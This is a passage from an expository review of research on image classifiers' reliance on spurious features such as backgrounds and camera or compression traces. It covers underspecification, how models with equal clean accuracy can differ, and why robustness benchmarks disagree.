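Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that encoders learn these traces for the same reason they learn backgrounds, because the traces help predict labels or captions. Football photographs, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They measured such links with Cramér's V:

V = √[ χ² / (n (min(r, c) − 1)) ],

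where n is the number of images, r and c are the numbers of classes and of camera or compression settings, and χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the two were unrelated. V runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). For JPEG settings it is only 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Even so, ConvNeXt, Swin and two kinds of ViT were consistently more sensitive to the traces after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The larger dataset that helped most models on Waterbirds was thus a disadvantage here, although the published models' training recipes also differed slightly.

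A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, then recompressed every training image. Each image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. When p was 0, the features of a trained ResNet-50 contained almost no information about compression. As p rose, they contained more, and compression interfered more with recognition. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Two sizes of ViT behaved the same way. In the ResNet trained on ordinary ImageNet, compression traces were strong in the middle layers and weaker in the later ones, but with a strong correlation they kept growing through the final layers.

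Captions had a similar effect. The researchers grouped LAION captions into 6,238 topics and chose three sets of 6.4 million images in which camera settings were weakly, normally or strongly linked to the topic. They trained CLIP models on each set, using a ResNet-50, a small ViT and a small ConvNeXt. In all three architectures, interference from the camera was greatest when the link was strong.

Correlations alone don't explain why CLIP is more sensitive to these traces than most models trained on labels. Augmentation may account for some of the difference. DINO and similar methods distort their training images much more heavily than CLIP does, which destroys many of the traces. Ramos and colleagues found that adding augmentation to image-text training reduced the traces.

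The effect on an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions is modest and easy to reduce. The last three columns of the table show the accuracy gap, in points, between when matching traces help and when they hurt.

| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Compression | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| With colour changes, blur and greyscale | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
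| With an added linear layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| With both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The added layer transforms the features of an already trained network so that a classifier can no longer easily identify the compression. Although the layer was trained only on JPEG settings, it also reduced the influence of resizing and of the camera. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with the Whac-A-Mole problem. The two findings are compatible because compression and resizing leave related patterns in the pixels, while a forest road and a cow have little in common visually.

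Training with the extra augmentations also raised accuracy on ImageNet Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0% and on ImageNet-R from 34.5% to 37.7%. Reduced sensitivity to traces may have contributed, but greyscale training images also look more like sketches than colour images do, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

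## Why models with equal clean accuracy differ

Suppose that 5% of the test images break a correlation, the same share as in the Waterbirds training set. A model that gets 97% of the other images right, but only 40% of these exceptions, has a clean accuracy of

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.15%.

A second model that gets 94.15% of both kinds of image right has the same clean accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, the first model's accuracy would drop to 68.5%, while the second's would stay at 94.15%.

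Clean accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on rare exceptions. On Waterbirds, DeiT-B/16 and BiT-S-R50x1 had similar average accuracies but worst-group accuracies 19 points apart. If exceptions make up 5% of the images, a model with a clean accuracy of 94.15% must score between 93.8% and 99.1% on the ordinary images, but it can score anywhere from 0% to 100% on the exceptions. A one-point gain on the ordinary images offsets a 19-point loss on the exceptions. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so an exception that makes up 5% of a class appears in two or three of them.

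This explains how a large difference can stay hidden, but not why training produces one model and not the other.

### Many solutions to the same training problem

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Parts of the procedure other than the data then determine which of these models it returns.

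A linear model shows how this can happen. Let the label y be 1 or −1. In every training image, the core feature equals y and the spurious feature equals s·y, where s is its scale. A model with weights a and b fits these images perfectly whenever a + sb = 1. On an exception, where the spurious feature has the wrong sign, its score for the correct class is a − sb, which can be positive or negative. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the perfect fit with the smallest a² + b²:

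a = 1/(1 + s²), b = s/(1 + s²).

| Scale of the spurious feature | Contribution of the core feature | Contribution of the spurious feature | Score on ordinary images | Score on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 (right) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 (wrong) |

Both models classify every ordinary image correctly, but one misclassifies every image that breaks the spurious correlation. In a real network, the architecture, training objective and pretraining data all affect the scale of the features, so each can change which feature the network relies on.

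D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a model must use the spurious feature to be as accurate as possible on the training distribution. Their example of structural failure is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a network that ignored them would lose clean accuracy. Two networks trained in the same way should therefore have the same fault. When the problem is underspecification, their faults can differ, and it should be possible to remove a fault without losing clean accuracy.

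Real datasets can involve both. Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds lowered average accuracy by about 4 points. This is consistent with a structural conflict, because the background helps classification when the image groups appear in the same proportions as in training.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet to see how much networks with similar clean accuracy can differ. They varied only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a large BiT model from the same pretrained weights, changing only the seed and how they set the initial weights for fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The four kinds of damage come from ImageNet-C at its highest strength.

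| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the range within two standard deviations of the average ResNet-50 accuracy is about 15% to 25%. Random variation in the choice of 50,000 test images amounts to only about 0.2 points, too little to explain this spread. ImageNet accuracy also didn't predict which networks would perform best on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, as all its correlations with those results were compatible with zero.

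The ResNet-50s in the seed experiment differed on pixelated images, but pixelation isn't a spurious feature. They hardly differed on ObjectNet, which does vary the setting. When researchers repeated the fine-tuning of ViTs and BiTs on Waterbirds, the standard deviation between runs was at most 2 points, much less than the effect of changing the pretraining data. The seed experiment proves that clean accuracy doesn't determine how a network behaves on other data, but the training data and recipe probably affect reliance on spurious features more than the seed does.

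A medical example comes closer to a spurious cue. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights. Performance varied more between networks on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was nearly identical for two of the networks on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

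### EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4

Published models differ in much more than their random seed. Among the 42 that Singla and colleagues tested on Salient ImageNet-1M, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by 0.37 points in clean accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. The table also includes a second pair, Swin-T and ResNet-50, whose clean accuracies are even closer.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
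|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18% | 91.16% | 82.32% | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | 87.55% | 81.93% | 67.70% | 0.28 |
| Swin-T | 92.19% | 91.45% | 86.33% | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 0.46 |

EfficientNet-B4 leads Inception-V4 not only when the noise covers the surroundings but also, by almost 15 points, when it covers the core features, so it seems to tolerate noise better wherever it falls. RCS, which adjusts for overall noise tolerance, differs by only 0.05 between the two models. In the second pair, Swin-T has the higher core accuracy but ResNet-50 has the higher RCS. Both pairs are good evidence that models with equal clean accuracy can behave very differently under noise, but much weaker evidence about which model depends more on the surroundings.

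The dataset's 226,946 test images and 1,054,221 training images add up to 1,281,167, which is the size of ImageNet's training set. Most of the published models had therefore almost certainly trained on the test images. Two models with equal clean accuracy might therefore perform differently on new photographs.

### Training a ResNet-50 with core masks

The same masks can also guide training. Singla and colleagues call their method core risk minimisation. Standard training minimises the average loss on the original images, while core risk minimisation minimises it on images with noise everywhere except on the core features:

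min_θ E_(x,c,y) E_z [ ℓ(f_θ(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y) ].

Here θ are the network's weights, f_θ(x) its class scores for image x, ℓ the loss, and y the label. The mask c is 1 on core features and 0 elsewhere, and z is random noise. If no mask is available, c can be set to 1 everywhere, which is equivalent to standard training.

Averaging over all possible noise is impractical, so they tried two approximations:

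- Noise outside the core: draw one sample of noise per image. Networks overfitted to the noise and lost clean accuracy when every batch contained it, so some batches, chosen at random, stay clean.
- A gradient penalty: add ‖(1 − c) ⊙ ∇_x ℓ‖² to the loss. The gradient ∇_x ℓ measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the loss, so the penalty discourages sensitivity to pixels outside the core.

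The ResNet-50s were trained from scratch on the training images and tested on the test images, so unlike the published networks, they hadn't seen the test set. The table gives averages over four trials and the variation between them.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.69 |
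| Gradient penalty | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.63 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.76 |

Together, the two methods raised core accuracy by 11.84 points and clean accuracy by 0.58. The gain in clean accuracy is smaller than the variation between trials of standard training, so it is safer to conclude only that clean accuracy didn't fall. Underspecification would lead us to expect this result, because the labels alone allowed solutions with very different core accuracies, and the masks supplied the missing information.

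However, part of the gain in core accuracy may have come from training the networks on the same kind of images used to test them, with noise outside the core. The gradient penalty alone, which adds no noise, raised core accuracy by only 2.35 points and left RCS almost unchanged. The networks trained with noise didn't simply become more tolerant of noise in general, because their spurious accuracy fell slightly. But they could have learned to ignore the surroundings only when those are noisy. Testing them on images with swapped backgrounds would help show whether they did.

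### CLIP-type models with similar ImageNet accuracy

The widest gaps come from the study of 194 zero-shot models. Sarridis and colleagues point to three models whose ImageNet accuracies are within about 2 points of each other but which score 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. The table lists these three first, followed by versions of the last two that take smaller images.

| Model | Image size | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
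|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-SO400M/14 | 384 | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-gopt/16 | 384 | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| MetaCLIP2 ViT-bigG/14 | 378 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-gopt/16 | 256 | 84.5% | 85.9% | 50.4% |
| MetaCLIP2 ViT-bigG/14 | 224 | 79.9% | 86.1% | 52.0% |

Larger images raised the SigLIP2 model's UrbanCars score by 23 points and lowered the MetaCLIP2 model's by 21, while both models' CelebA scores changed by no more than 0.1 points. With about 125 images per group, the UrbanCars changes are too large to be chance. Some factor with little effect on ImageNet or CelebA scores strongly affects UrbanCars scores, and the direction of its effect varies by model.

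Something other than reliance on the background and the extra object may explain the difference. The prompts describe many of the country cars badly, and a model might handle a poor prompt differently at another image size. ImageNet accuracy is also only a stand-in for clean accuracy here, because it comes from a different task. A stricter comparison would match the models by accuracy on UrbanCars images in which both cues agree with the car, then compare their accuracy on images in which both disagree.

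### When shifted accuracy follows clean accuracy

These cases seem to conflict with a well-established regularity. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on data from the training source with its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line:

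Φ⁻¹(A_shift) = m·Φ⁻¹(A_clean) + c.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch up. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above such a curve.

| Shift | Models | Share of variance the line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
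| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, but not off it. The line fits worst for the wildlife photographs, which are the most relevant to spurious features because a new camera site brings a new background.

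Models with equal clean accuracy can also differ in shifted accuracy even when R² is high, because R² measures the scatter around the line relative to the spread across all the models. That spread is large when the models range from very weak to very strong. If shifted accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.99 would leave about 2 points of scatter around the line. The 50 ResNet-50s differed by about that much on pixelated images. Clean and shifted accuracy can therefore follow a line across models of widely varying quality but be uncorrelated among models of the same quality.

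### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. The clearest is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, where the shifted images come from a hospital missing from the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Strong augmentation reduced this variation but didn't remove it.

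In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same dataset. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze their features, and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the last layers with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had slightly lower accuracy on the new one. To cover a wider range of models, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. These classifiers clearly showed the falling trend, along with a rising trend among the weaker ones. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the last layers trained for ten passes, the falling trend disappeared and the plotted points formed a vertical line, as in an earlier study by other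 researchers. They argue that earlier work missed inverse correlations because it sampled too narrow a range of models.

Clean and shifted accuracy also traded off on Waterbirds. Teney and colleagues trained networks with several methods and ten seeds, and measured both accuracies after every epoch. The epochs with the best clean accuracy weren't those with the best shifted accuracy, so using clean accuracy to decide when to stop training gave a worse model for the shifted images. They found inverse correlations between the two accuracies, to varying degrees, on four of the five other datasets they tried.

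The opening arithmetic shows when to expect such a reversal. Suppose a change in training raises accuracy on ordinary images by 1 point and lowers it on exceptions by k points. If exceptions make up 5% of the clean test set, clean accuracy rises when k is below 19. If they make up a share q of the shifted set, shifted accuracy falls when k is above (1 − q)/q.

| Exceptions in the shifted set | Values of k that raise clean accuracy but lower shifted accuracy |
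|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 9 to 19 |
| 50% | 1 to 19 |
| 100% | 0 to 19 |

Any trade-off can only be small under a mild shift, but it can be large on a test set like that of Waterbirds, where half the birds appear on the unusual background. The trend also depends on which models are compared. If they differ mainly in how well they recognise the object, the better ones are more accurate on both kinds of image, which produces a rising line. The line falls if the models recognise the object equally well but use the background to different degrees.

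Teney and colleagues match each pattern to a kind of shift:

| Shifted accuracy plotted against clean accuracy | Kind of shift |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild, so that what helps on the training source also helps on the new data |
| Vertical line | Several features predict the label in training, but not all of them stay reliable |
| No clear trend | The same, with models that also vary in clean accuracy |
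| Flat line at low accuracy | So severe that nothing the models learned carries over |
| Falling line | A feature that helps in training misleads on the new data, as when two classes swap backgrounds |

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that accuracy on the original distribution can be negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause this, and so can noisy data combined with spurious features. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data.

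### Whether robustness is one property

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for methods that reduce reliance on spurious correlations and found that different tests often rank the methods differently. This suggests that robustness to spurious features is not a single property. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer, came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts. Across all the methods, results on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

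One explanation is that some of these benchmarks hardly test spurious features. To check this, Bell and colleagues trained two versions of the same network, one in the standard way and one with extra weight on images from small groups. They then compared how well each explained the labels Y of the worst group's images X:

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted network) / P(Y | X, standard network) ].

A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. As it should, K fell when noise was added to the backgrounds of Waterbirds and rose when noise was added to the birds. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Reweighting didn't help on NICO++, so something else probably makes that dataset hard, and the disagreement between its results and those on Waterbirds is weak evidence about spurious features.

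Another benchmark, which uses the original photographs of ImageNet-9, failed every check. Accuracy barely differed between its groups, and all the methods scored about the same. This doesn't undermine the background gap, because that gap is calculated from two altered versions of the photographs.

Benchmarks still disagree after the poor ones are removed. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA, which both have a high K, were only mildly correlated. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from small differences between methods that change their ranking. When Bell and colleagues made a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, a different method came first, but it was only 0.3 points behind the best method on Waterbirds itself. There is also little evidence for their advice to choose a method by the benchmark with the closest K. This beat the usual practice of averaging over all benchmarks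 on six of eight datasets, but by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, and it did worse on the other two by 0.9 and 3.6 points.

The difficulty that a spurious correlation adds to a task has been attributed to three things: how often the cue and the class occur together, how easily the network can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the class. The last two depend on the network as well as the dataset, so a network may rely on one cue and hardly use another. Recognizing the object well should help against every cue, so a network's results on tests of different cues will probably agree somewhat, but they also depend on the particular cue.

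Bell and colleagues ranked training methods, not architectures or pretrained models, but the newer rankings of the 194 zero-shot models also depend on the test. MobileCLIP2 had the highest average of any model family on UrbanCars but came seventh on CelebA, where SigLIP led. Only six models were in the top 20 on both tests. Unrelated rankings would share about two, so these rankings appear to be related, but weakly. Four of the six are SigLIP or SigLIP2 models trained on Google's WebLI data, and three of those four are versions of a single design. Yet a large SigLIP2 model from the same data and training family scored 85.5% on CelebA's worst group and only 34.4% on UrbanCars' worst group.
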